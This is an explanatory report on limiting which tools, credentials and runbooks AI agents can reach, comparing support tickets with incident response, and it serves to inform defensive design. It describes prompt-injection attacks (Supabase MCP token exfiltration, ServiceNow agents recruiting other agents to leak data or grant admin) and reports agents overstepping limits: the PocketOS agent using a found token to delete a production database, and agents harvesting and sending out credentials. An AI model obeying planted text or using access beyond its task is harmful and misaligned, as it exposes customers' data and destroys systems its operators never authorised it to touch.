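# Limiting which tools, credentials and runbooks an AI agent can find: support work and incident response compared

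## What an agent can find, and why the task should matter

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is any operation the agent can call, such as searching logs or restarting a service. Companies connect agents to live systems for two different jobs. Support work is the routine handling of requests or tickets, and it should not change live systems beyond the case in hand. Incident response means diagnosing and ending a fault in a live service, often under time pressure. An agent answering a customer about a late parcel does not need the control that switches the shop to its standby database, but an agent repairing the shop's checkout may need it within minutes. Whoever sets up the agents has to decide what each can find. Limits that are too strict lead to over-blocking, which means withholding a tool or document that the task needs, and this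 can prolong an outage.

### From a request to an action

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final answer for the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call. The harness carries out any requested call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before the loop ends.

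Most useful tools require a login. A credential is the key, password or token that identifies the caller to a system and determines what the caller may do there. The model doesn't need to see the credential, because the harness can hold it and attach it to the call.

Operations teams also keep runbooks, which are written procedures for operating or repairing a service. *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, includes a template with fields for the tools used, the special permissions and the person to contact if things go wrong. Anyone who reads a runbook in that form learns which controls exist and what access they require. *OPS07-BP04 Use playbooks to investigate issues*, also from AWS, describes a separate document, the playbook, that guides the search for a cause. A runbook then guides the mitigation, the action that stops the harm.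 Mitigation requires permission to change things, while investigation mostly requires permission to read.

### How an agent learns what exists

The most obvious way for an agent to find a tool is through the tool list in its prompt, which gives each tool's name, description and inputs. Bolin's sample list for Codex has a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search and a weather forecast. The forecast comes from an outside server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that servers use to offer tools to agents. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits, four times the level at the start of the year.

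According to Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search tool*, the definitions from five common workplace servers fill about 55,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) before the model has done any work, and the model gets worse at choosing tools when it has more than 30 to 50. Anthropic gives these figures for its own product and describes no test behind them. Its remedy is tool search, in which the harness marks most tools as deferred and the model searches the catalogue by pattern or in plain words. Each search returns up to five matches by default, which the model can then call.

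That arrangement does not restrict which tools the agent can find, because every deferred tool is still in the catalogue and the right query brings it up. OpenAI's *Tool search* also describes a setting in which the company's own application runs the search and chooses which tools to return, for instance according to the project or the customer account. Search can then serve as a discovery filter, a rule that determines which tools or documents the agent can see.

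An agent can also learn about tools and credentials from documents. OpenAI offers retrieval from a customer's files as a ready-made tool, and a search for "checkout slow" in an operations library may well return a runbook that names controls. An agent with a shell can also open files directly. In Bolin's walk-through, the model issues a shell command to print a project's README, and the contents go into the next prompt. A password in a deployment script would reach the prompt the same way. A short tool list is therefore weak evidence of what an agent knows about.

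### One shop, two tasks

An invented online shop runs its checkout as several identical copies, called replicas, in front of one database, and has twelve tools for its agents. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, recommends sorting access by the damage it could do in the wrong hands, and the table follows that idea.

| Tool | Risk | Support ticket | Checkout outage |
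|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Low | Yes | No |
| Search orders | Low | Yes | No |
| Read logs | Low | No | Yes |
| Read metrics | Low | No | Yes |
| Read runbook | Low | Yes, on returns and refunds | Yes, on the checkout |
| Draft reply | Medium | Yes | No |
| Restart one replica | Medium | No | Yes |
| Scale service (add or remove replicas) | Medium | No | Yes |
| Roll back release (return to the previous version) | High | No | If a new release caused the fault |
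| Write to database | High | No | Only to repair damaged records |
| Fail over database (switch to the standby) | High | No | If the database has failed |
| Issue refund | High | If the shop owes one | No |

The ticket needs at most five tools and the outage at most eight. Both need the tool that reads runbooks, but they need different runbooks. If one agent has access to all twelve tools for every job, at least seven are surplus whenever it answers a ticket. The number of surplus tools is a crude measure of exposure.

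The ratings depend on how the shop builds each tool. Searching orders is low risk only if the search is limited to the customer who wrote in. A search across all customers exposes names and addresses, and Barrett and colleagues rate reading sensitive data as medium or high risk in their example.

The last two columns are based on the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) apply the rule to agents and add that extra rights for one action should end when the action does.

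The rule is much easier to follow for the support ticket than for the incident. A customer who asks about a double charge has more or less told the shop which tools the job will take. When the checkout fails, nobody knows yet whether the cause is a bad release, a dead database or a rush of visitors. Each cause calls for a different control, and the ones for a bad release and a dead database are high-risk. Granting all three controls at the first alarm gives the agent more than the job will turn out to need, but granting none leaves customers unable to pay while the agent waits for somebody to approve the right one.

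### Three places to set a limit

The shop can limit which tools the agent sees, which calls its systems accept, and what the credential permits. MCP has one request for listing tools and another for calling one. A server may shorten the list based on the caller's authorization, but it must still check calls because the specification also requires servers to implement access controls.

Suppose the shop limits only what the support agent sees. It takes the refund tool off the agent's list, but the refund server still accepts any call that carries the shop's key. The refund runbook still names the tool, so a model that has read the runbook can write a call to it. If the harness forwards calls without checking them against the list, the server issues the refund. Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's rules apply here: a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, and the system should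 check every access to every object.

Now suppose the shop relies on call checks, rules that allow, refuse or hold a call when the agent tries to act. The harness holds each request to roll back a release until an engineer approves it. But somebody has also given the agent a general shell for convenience, and the password for the deployment system sits in a script the agent can read. The agent can run the script and start the rollback without triggering the check. This can happen without an attacker if the script looks like the quickest way to finish the task. Codex has a similar boundary. Bolin writes that its sandbox covers its own shell, while tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Barrett and colleagues advise against open-ended command sessions in general. They prefer small interfaces that each do one thing, because a company can then grant permission for one action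 at a time.

Limiting only the credential also fails, though less obviously. *After the identity fix*, a trade-press commentary in SC Media, describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to summarise a PDF. Hidden text in the file leads the agent to change a customer's email address to one the attacker controls and then trigger a password reset. Every credential is short-lived and narrow, and every call is valid. The credentials cover both actions because some tasks need them, but summarising a PDF needs neither, so a discovery filter tied to that task would have kept both tools out of reach.

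Where the limit is applied also affects the cost of changing it partway through a task. Model providers save money by reusing their computation on the part of a prompt that has stayed the same. Bolin lists changing the tools mid-conversation among the things that force an expensive recomputation. OpenAI's tool search avoids this when it adds tools, by placing them at the end of the prompt, but removing a loaded tool loses the saving from that point on. Removing tools mid-task therefore costs more than adding them, which is awkward for anyone who wants an agent's rights to end with the action that needed them. A call check or a credential can change without altering the prompt, so that is probably the place to withdraw rights.

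### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The hidden text in the PDF is a prompt injection, which is text that steers an agent into doing something its user did not ask for. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) calls the injection indirect when it is in material the agent reads, to distinguish it from an instruction that a malicious user types directly. A support agent is easily exposed to indirect injection because strangers write the tickets. An incident agent can be exposed too, since logs often record what customers type.

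Security engineers knew about the underlying fault long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it a licence to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it write to that file, and the billing information was lost.

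The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used its own right on the user's behalf. In Hardy's account, the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Attempts to fix this with rules went badly. A check on the file name would have broken legitimate uses, and the rule for when a program may open a file eventually grew to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a token that both names one object and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it to give.

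An agent repeats this arrangement with more parties. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that the actor choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the program holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different. They treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content gains the human user's authority. In one respect the agent is worse off than Hardy's compiler, because text it reads can change which action it takes next. An outsider could give the compiler a wrong file name, but the compiler's code still fixed what it would do with the file.

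Limiting tools by task reduces what an injection can reach. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a plan in which the agent calculates a total and then emails it. The email tool should be unavailable during the calculation, so that injected text can't make the agent send a message then. This doesn't protect the tools a step does need. If a ticket calls for a refund, the refund tool must be available, and injected text in that ticket can make the agent refund the wrong order. Following Hardy's remedy, the shop could issue a permission that covers only a refund on the order in this ticket, up to the amount paid, so the agent would have no way to name another order.

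### What on-call engineers get in an emergency

Companies first faced this problem with their staff. The engineer on call to answer alarms needs more access during an outage than on a quiet day. Cloud Native Now's *Privilege Escalation in Cloud-Native App Production Environments* describes the common solution, which is to give the engineer temporary extra permissions on live systems to resolve the emergency. The strategy document *How should we control access to user data?* instead gives engineers in an active on-call rotation a standing exemption from its rule that staff lose any role they haven't used for 90 days, presumably so that they don't discover during an outage that a permission has lapsed.

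Google's engineers describe a stronger measure called breakglass, named after fire alarms behind glass, which bypasses the authorization system completely. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the risk by asking how many of the commands their readers type by hand during an outage could make it worse with one typo. The check on breakglass comes afterwards, when a team may go through the past week's uses at its weekly meeting. This puts some social pressure on engineers to use the narrower tools. If engineers keep using breakglass for the same job, the company probably lacks a safe tool for it.

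Google also attaches a structured reason, such as a bug, ticket or customer case number, to events in its access logs. A program can then check that the payment details a support worker viewed belong to the customer who opened the case. This check would be much harder to automate with free-text reasons.

Not all of these controls carry over to agents. A case number works as well for an agent as for a person, and the receiving system can check it before the call goes through. The weekly review restrains an engineer who will be in the meeting, but it does much less to restrain an agent that can make hundreds of calls before anyone opens the log. For an agent, access has to be linked to its reason at the time of the call, or earlier, when someone writes a task template (an approved description of one kind of task and the access that comes with it).

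## Support work with more access than it needs: Supabase and ServiceNow

In 2025, two groups of security researchers tested agents that listed support tickets or sorted them into categories. In both tests, the agent could read private data far beyond the ticket and had a way to pass it on. A company may not think hard about this access, because support work changes almost nothing and so looks like a safe first use of agents.

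### A list of tickets and a key to the whole database

Supabase hosts databases for application developers and publishes an MCP server that lets an AI assistant query them. In mid-2025 General Analysis demonstrated an attack that uses this server, which Willison (2025) quotes and discusses in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. In the demonstration, a developer asks Cursor, a coding assistant, to list the latest support tickets. One of them, filed by an attacker, contains instructions for the assistant to read a private table of access tokens and post the contents as a new message in the ticket. If the assistant complies, the attacker can read the tokens by opening the ticket.

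The task needed only permission to read the tickets, but the assistant had a service role key, which is exempt from row-level security, the database's rules about which rows each user may see. The assistant could therefore read every table and could also write. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, with the developer's key corresponding to the compiler's licence.

Willison calls the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text that may carry malicious instructions, and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Users typically create it by accident when they connect several MCP servers, but Supabase's server could provide all three parts by itself.

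Supabase has three settings that narrow what its server offers. They differ a good deal in how much they would have helped here.

| Setting | What it removes | Effect on the ticket attack | Default in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Writing to the database, and all tools that change things | Blocks the message that carries the tokens out; the private table stays readable | Off, though Supabase recommends it |
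| Limit to one project | Other projects, and tools that manage the account | None, because the tickets and the tokens are in the same database | Off, though Supabase recommends it |
| Tool groups | Any group the developer leaves out | None, because the group that reads tickets also runs any other query | Every group on except storage |

The web address that Supabase's dashboard generates includes the recommended limits, but the first sample configuration in Supabase's README uses the bare address, which gives the assistant access to every project in the organisation. Supabase turns the storage tools off "to reduce tool count", not for security.

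Only read-only mode would have stopped this attack, because the agent could not have written the tokens back to the database. The tokens would still have entered the prompt, and if the developer had also connected a tool that sends email, the attacker could have used it to get them out. Willison still sees "enormous risk" in a read-only connection. None of the settings limits the agent to the one table the task needed, as a tool that only lists tickets would have.

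Supabase replied that September in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). It said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and objected that its server does not bypass row-level security. That is correct but not very reassuring, since Supabase also concedes that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in the demonstration. Its engineers had wrapped query results in warnings to the model to ignore any commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, though the company gives no figures. It concluded that nobody should connect an agent to production data, meaning the real data of a live service.

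Developers can follow that advice while building a prototype, but an agent that answers customers has to read real tickets, which are production data. Supabase also acknowledges that many of its users build directly on their live database and have no security team to stop them. In its 2026 documentation, Supabase repeats the advice and offers read-only mode as a fallback for anyone who must use real data. Its example of prompt injection there is a support ticket much like the one in the demonstration. Developers who register their own login application still have to grant it write access to every available scope, because the server doesn't yet support anything narrower.

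### Agents that enlist other agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run their IT help desks, and Now Assist is its family of AI agents. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, published the finding about these agents in November 2025. AppOmni sells a product that monitors them, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

A Now Assist agent that can't finish a request alone may hand part of it to another agent. A component called the Orchestrator looks for the most suitable one among agents that are on the same team and marked as discoverable. Costello found that the defaults met every condition for discovery. Both standard language models supported it, agents deployed to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team, and publishing an agent marked it as discoverable. By default, the filter therefore let through every agent in the channel,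 and each one was in effect another tool for the agent doing the work.

For the test, Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads incident tickets, then summarises and categorises them. The other reads, creates and updates records across a large family of tables. Costello then filed a ticket from an account that could create tickets but could not read anyone else's, and planted instructions in the description. When the administrator had the first agent process that ticket, it called on the second, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the one Costello had filed. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, planted text led the agents to give a user the administrator role or to email records out of the company.

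The agent needed to read only one ticket to categorise it, but what it could reach depended on which other agents shared its channel and who had started it, neither of which had anything to do with the task. Now Assist agents run by default with the rights of the person who starts them, so the same ticket was more dangerous when an administrator started the agent than when a junior colleague did.

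AppOmni recommends splitting the agents into teams that each contain only what one kind of task requires. The categorising agent would still have read the planted text, but it would have had no other agent to pass it to. This limits the damage, though an injection could still misuse whatever the team itself can do. AppOmni also recommends supervised execution, a call check in which a person reviews each action before it happens, for every tool that changes records or sends email. A system property, which ServiceNow leaves off by default, overrides this check by forcing an agent that has any unsupervised tool to run all of its tools unsupervised.

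Separate teams seem more reliable than supervision because they do not depend on anyone's attention. Under supervision, the administrator in Costello's test would have seen a request to update a ticket while processing a ticket, which is easy to approve without much thought. Supabase recommends the same kind of approval for each call and warns that users will tire of it.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this was alarming because it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". According to CyberScoop, the company did issue patches for a separate flaw in Now Assist. Unlike a patch, which protects every customer who installs it, a documentation change protects only those whose administrators read it and then rearrange their agents.

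The defaults have probably changed little since. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists Azure OpenAI as the default model provider in 2026, and it was one of the two providers that supported discovery in Costello's test. AppOmni mentions no change to automatic teams or to the discoverable setting.

### PocketOS: a key left on the disk

Both of those cases were tests, but PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies, lost a real database. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the event to 24 April 2026 and reports that the agent was on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a service for trying out changes. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, the company's founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*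 that the agent deleted the production database and all the backups stored with it.

The hosting company, Railway, confirms the central facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab writes there that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, the disk that held the database. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything; it did so while trying to fix something unrelated, with no attacker or planted text involved.

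The task needed access to staging, but the token covered everything in the account. Railway also issues tokens for a single project that a customer can limit to one environment, and a token limited to staging could not have touched the production volume. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest way through it produced the broadest token.

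A shorter tool list would not have helped, because the agent sent a command straight to Railway's API, which deleted volumes at once. Railway already had an MCP server with a fixed set of tools and short-lived logins, and a dashboard that kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the agent used neither. The situation is the same as that of the invented shop whose deployment password sits in a script, except that here a company lost its database for a time. If the harness had held the credential, the agent would not have found it on the disk.

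Railway recovered the data from its own copies. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives this incident as the reason.

### Failures by type of task

PocketOS is a single, unusually well-publicised case. Al Hasan and Biswas looked for a pattern across many cases in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026). They collected 16,586 problem reports from the public GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures, which the study defines as unintended harm during ordinary use.

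Bug fixing and setup or configuration account for more than 65% of the 547 incidents. In bug fixing, the reviewers counted 125 cases in which the agent broke an explicit instruction or constraint and 77 destructive operations, such as deleting working code. In setup, they counted 90 broken instructions or constraints and 65 destructive operations. One incident can count under several headings. Documentation tasks produced 46 failures and optimisation 18. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that failures rise with the write access a task requires, and they recommend permissions that vary with the task.

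The recommendation is sensible, but these counts support it only weakly because they cover reported failures and not how many tasks went well. If developers ask for bug fixes and setup about eight times as often as they ask for documentation, the failure rates are roughly equal. Al Hasan and Biswas themselves say that their figures are not comparative risk estimates. Their sorting of tasks is also debatable, since they treat optimisation as low in write access even though speeding up a program usually means editing it.

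Their severity ratings are better evidence, because the share of failures rated severe doesn't depend on how common the task is. Reviewers rated 65.1% of the bug-fixing failures and 68.4% of the setup failures as high or critical, compared with under half for documentation and optimisation. Some of that gap may still be due to differences in who files reports.

Reporting matters even more for leaks. The study counts 170 incidents with data loss and 101 with a security breach. A developer notices when 3,000 lines of code disappear but may never notice that a password has ended up in another company's logs. Issue trackers favour visible failures, as Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge, so the smaller number of breaches is weak evidence of how common they are. In one reported case, which resembles PocketOS but ended differently, a developer asked an agent to debug an authorization error, and the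 agent searched the machine for credentials, found some in a settings file and sent them out in a request.

### The risk of changing and the risk of disclosing

A support agent can change something it shouldn't, or show something to someone who shouldn't see it. People who call support work low-risk usually mean that it can't break much, and by that measure the label fits. Write access is a fair guide to the risk of unwanted changes. The risk of disclosure depends on what the agent can read, whose text it reads, and whether anything it produces reaches an outsider. Neither 2025 test needed the agent to restart a service or damage a record, and a shop could give its ticket agent no high-risk controls and still leak its customers' addresses.

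Support work carries all three risks. The agent reads text from strangers and needs access to customer records, and its main job is to send replies, which can carry data out of the company. Read-only mode suits a developer who wants to list tickets, but an agent that answers them has to write somewhere customers can read.

This also makes it misleading to rate a write by how much it damages the data. The harmful write in Costello's test edited the description of one ticket, and the one in the Supabase demonstration added a message to a support thread. Both would rate near the bottom of any sensible scale of damage to data.

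Leaks are also harder to recover from than deletions. Railway could restore a deleted database, and a 48-hour delay makes the next mistaken deletion less damaging, but backups and delays can't undo a leak. Although the owner of a stolen token can cancel it, nobody can make leaked names and addresses private again. To prevent disclosure, the limit has to apply before the agent reads the data.

If the invented shop's order search is limited to one customer, planted text could at worst make the agent reveal that customer's own orders and the contents of the returns runbook. The runbook is therefore worth checking for information that would help a fraudster, such as the amount below which nobody reviews a refund.

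An agent that sees only one customer's records can't tell that forty others reported the same double charge this morning, so it may treat a checkout fault as one customer's problem. The shop could add a tool that returns only the number of similar tickets, which would alert the agent to the pattern without showing it anyone else's data or any more text from strangers.

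## Read-only access for diagnosis: OpenAI's example incident agent and the AOI study

When a checkout fails, most of the early work is reading to find out which errors are occurring, when they started and what changed just before. A company can therefore give an incident agent broad read access without letting it change anything. OpenAI's *Build an SRE agent for incident response* is a worked example with code (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping live services running). It uses an invented alert about a checkout service whose error rate has reached 18.7%, along with sample logs and metrics, so it shows how to restrict an agent but not how well that agent diagnoses real faults.

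### What OpenAI's agent can reach

An alert from a monitoring service starts the agent, which investigates and posts its findings in the on-call engineers' Slack channel.

| What the agent uses | What it can do | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence function | Read metrics, logs and deployments | The company's own code |
| Incident history | Look up past outages and their fixes | The company's own code |
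| GitHub's MCP server | Read commits, pull requests and files | A read-only address, a list of five tools, and a token for one repository |
| AWS DevOps Agent | Investigate the cloud infrastructure | A token, with no list of allowed tools |
| Runbooks | Read any file in the folder | A read-only folder |
| Rollback proposal | Ask to return to the previous version | A person has to decide, and approval executes nothing |

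The GitHub connection has the most careful limits. The agent connects to an address where GitHub offers only reading tools, and the harness allows five of those. The token can read only the affected repository's contents and pull requests. OpenAI says that "token permissions enforce access". The address and the harness's list filter which tools the agent can discover. If either contained a mistake, GitHub would still refuse a change made with that token.

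OpenAI's service calls GitHub directly, so the GitHub token never enters the sandbox, the closed-off container where the agent runs commands. The PocketOS agent came across Railway's token on disk, which can't happen with the GitHub token here. The sandbox does hold one credential, the OpenAI key that connects it to the service, and an agent with a shell could presumably print it.

The AWS connection is less restricted because OpenAI's example sets no tool list for it, so the example's agent gets whatever the server offers. The server belongs to the AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in a customer's AWS systems. Classmethod, a Japanese IT company, found 24 tools on it, including one that creates an investigation. According to AWS re:Post's *Call AWS DevOps Agent from Kiro and Claude Code over MCP*, a client can also open a support case with AWS and attach the investigation. Doing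 so changes nothing in the shop's systems, but it sends details of the incident to another company.

The customer sets the AWS agent's read permissions elsewhere. For Kubernetes, a common system for running services in containers, AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* describes a read-only policy that the customer can narrow to parts of a cluster. Anyone checking what OpenAI's agent can reach has to check those settings as well. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can use the same AWS server through a plugin supplied by AWS. If the server is unavailable, the plugin offers direct access to AWS's programming interface instead. A large AWS fault could therefore replace narrow access with broad access during an incident.

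The limits on documents are the weakest. The prompt directs the agent to the runbook named after the affected service, but the harness mounts the whole folder, so the agent can open every other service's runbook too. Mounting only that runbook would turn the instruction into a discovery filter, but it would also cause over-blocking. For example, if the checkout was failing because of the payment service, the agent would not have the payment service's runbook.

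### Tool lists, unlisted calls and read-only labels

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) stopped MCP servers from showing different tools to different connections. The list can still vary with the caller's authorization, but not with what the agent has called before. A company that wants one tool list for tickets and another for outages can issue a different credential for each, use a separate address, as GitHub does for reading, or filter the list in the harness, as OpenAI does with its five tools.

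The code of GitHub's server is public, so a model's training data may include the names of unlisted tools. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) tested whether the server would accept a call to one. The test ran the server locally in read-only mode, which removed the tool that creates a repository from the list, and then called that tool anyway. The server returned an error saying the tool was unknown. Its filter evidently covers calls as well as the list, unlike that of the invented shop's refund server.

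The writer also read the code to see how the server decides which tools are read-only. GitHub's developers attach a label, the read-only hint, to each tool, and read-only mode drops every tool whose label isn't set to true. The server therefore drops a tool if a developer forgets the label, which is safe, but it keeps a tool that can write data if a developer labels it read-only by mistake. For this reason, Classmethod advises combining the mode with a narrow token, as OpenAI's example does.

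The read-only hint is one of four annotations in MCP. The others indicate whether a change is destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. In a March post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain that clients should assume the worst on all four when a tool has no annotations. The protocol can't verify annotations, so whoever runs a server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files. Clients must therefore distrust the hints unless they trust the server. GitHub can build a filter on its own hints because it writes both the labels and the tools. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox when a guarantee is needed. They also report that only about 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode.

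A tool accurately labeled read-only can't change anything, but an agent can still disclose what it reads through that tool. Text planted in a log could lead OpenAI's agent to copy something private into the Slack channel or propose a needless rollback.

### Okta's filter and the cost of long lists

OpenAI's tool list is the same whoever is on call. Okta's *Fewer tools, fewer tokens* (2026) describes an access management product, sold by Okta, in which the list depends on identity. An administrator sets which tools each identity may use, and Okta shows an agent only those tools when it connects to an MCP server. Okta then checks the permission again before any call runs.

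Okta's argument is mostly about money. A company pays for the definition of every listed tool on every turn, whether or not the agent uses it, and refusing a call later doesn't recover that money. Okta calls this the "tool tax" and reports that in some scenarios its filter removed more than 90% of the visible tools and cut the cost of describing them by a similar amount.

That figure comes from Okta's internal modelling, not from customers. Okta took the tools on its MCP server, defined five kinds of user, from a read-only helpdesk worker to a super administrator, and assumed how much traffic each would produce. The largest cuts were presumably for the users with the fewest rights. Okta did not measure whether agents still finished their tasks.

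Filtering also saves less than it seems to, because tool search and the providers' discount for an unchanged prompt already reduce the same cost. Security is a better reason to filter, but the user's identity only roughly indicates which tools a task needs. An engineer who is allowed to roll back releases gets the same long list of tools when asking the agent to summarise a ticket.

### AOI: separate agents for reading and writing

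OpenAI's agent only proposes repairs. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called Autonomous Operations Intelligence that also carries them out, but with separate agents for reading and writing. The Observer plans the investigation and tracks hypotheses, but can't run commands. The Probe runs read-only commands, such as listing services or printing logs, and the Executor runs commands that change things. A fourth agent, the Compressor, shortens the output before the Observer sees it.

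At each of up to 15 steps, the Observer sends the Probe, sends the Executor or submits an answer. The Executor can ask for one round of reading before it acts. Its commands must match one of 47 permitted patterns, and the system logs them all.

Yang and colleagues say the system can write only after it has gathered and verified enough evidence. In their published procedure, though, the Observer alone judges what is enough. When it chooses to execute, the Executor runs without human approval or a separate check of the evidence. The firm limit is the set of 47 patterns, which is the same for every fault. The split also protects only partly against prompt injection, because text planted in a log could remain in the Compressor's output and reach the Observer, which directs the Executor.

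The test used AIOpsLab, a benchmark that injects faults into three applications running on live Kubernetes clusters. In each of its 86 tasks, an agent must detect whether something is wrong (32 tasks), locate the faulty component (28), identify the type of cause (13) or repair the fault (13). Yang and colleagues compared AOI with the benchmark's own reference agent and with STRATUS, an earlier system that also uses several agents.

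| System and model | Detect | Locate | Find cause | Repair | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference agent, GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 14.7% |
| STRATUS, GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 25.0% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 43.0% |
| AOI, GPT-4o-mini | 90.6% | 32.1% | 38.5% | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| Reference agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.8% | 53.6% | 15.4% | 76.9% | 57.0% |
| STRATUS, Qwen3-14B, average of five runs | 41.3% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% | 22.1% |
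| AOI, Qwen3-14B, average of five runs | 66.9% | 27.9% | 7.7% | 23.1% | 38.6% |

The other rows are single runs. With the same model, AOI beats STRATUS by about 15 points on GPT-4o-mini and 16 on Qwen3-14B, a small model that companies can run themselves. The study's headline figure for Qwen3-14B is higher, 66.3% against 41.9%, because it counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Counting the best of five is a poor measure for repairs, since a live outage doesn't reset between attempts. AOI repaired three of the 13 faults in each run, but not always the same three, and it repaired six at least once.

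Yang and colleagues credit much of the gain to the split. They argue that an agent can investigate further when investigating can't break anything, and that requiring it to gather evidence first prevents hasty repairs. They saw STRATUS damage the system with premature repairs, though they don't report how often.

No experiment tests the split separately from the rest of the design. AOI also has the Compressor and a memory that combines summaries of old steps with details of the latest one, and either could explain part of the gain. The study's only ablation, a test that adds or removes parts to see what each contributes, covers two training methods. On 37 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, these methods raised the average success rate from 24.9% to 33.8%. Testing the split would require running the same system with a Probe that is allowed to write. The detection results are a reason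 to run that test, because AOI also beat STRATUS at detecting faults, which requires no change to the system.

For repairs, the model seems to matter more than the split. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired ten of the 13 faults with the plain reference agent, while AOI with GPT-4o-mini repaired seven. Nobody ran Sonnet inside AOI, and all three models are well behind those available at the end of 2026, so the study doesn't show whether a current model would gain anything from the split.

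Another result suggests that diagnosis and repair are partly separate skills. When Yang and colleagues trained the Observer and tested it on 63 unseen tasks, overall success rose from 33.7% to 42.9%, but repair success stayed at one task in seven. They point out that the Executor writes the repair commands, so a better Observer doesn't improve them.

In one case, somebody had deleted the definition of a storage type, and the databases of a hotel booking application couldn't start. The Probe listed the failing components and found that their storage requests were for a type that no longer existed. The Executor recreated the definition, deleted the stuck requests and then restarted every part of the application. The Probe confirmed that all 12 parts were running. The process took 19 minutes.

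Deleting those requests was harmless because no storage was attached to them yet, but the same kind of command can destroy data on a healthy database. A list of permitted commands is therefore a crude limit on repairs unless it also accounts for what each command will act on.

### Low-risk and high-risk repairs

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents for network and IT operations, proposes dividing mitigations into two sets. The low-risk set contains actions that have a well-tested method for undoing them. The high-risk set contains changes that have lasting side effects or affect what the rest of the system relies on, such as restructuring a database or permanently editing a configuration. Each organisation would decide which actions belong in each set.

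The agent would then choose the mitigation *a* that minimises Impact(*a*) + λ × Risk(*a*), subject to *g*(*a*, *E*, Π) = 1, where λ sets how heavily risk counts. The gate *g* is a call check that considers the action, the evidence *E* gathered so far and the organisation's policy Π. It equals 1 only if the policy, approvals and required checks all allow the action, so the agent cannot choose an action that fails the gate, however good its score. The two sets are part of Π, so they don't appear separately in the formula. Bilal and colleagues insist that this policy should not be left to the prompt, and the risk of prompt injection is a good reason to agree. They present the formula as an untested template that still needs calibrating.

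The earlier table rated rolling back a release at the invented shop as high-risk because of the damage it could do if misused. Under this division, a rollback is low-risk if the shop regularly practises rollbacks and can return to the new version within minutes, unless the release also changed the database in a way the old version can't handle. Failing over the database is high-risk under both. Bilal and colleagues note that switching between front-end servers that store nothing is generally safe, while changing which copy of a database leads can disrupt the order of writes or lose some of them.

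Little evidence supports giving agents any write access. Bilal and colleagues found 13 evaluated systems in which a language model did operational work. Eight were read-only, and six of those had some connection to real production work. Of the five that could propose or make limited changes, four had been evaluated only in controlled settings. None of the 13 had been tested through the full sequence of proposing a change, having it independently verified, carrying it out and rolling it back.

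### Once the cause is known

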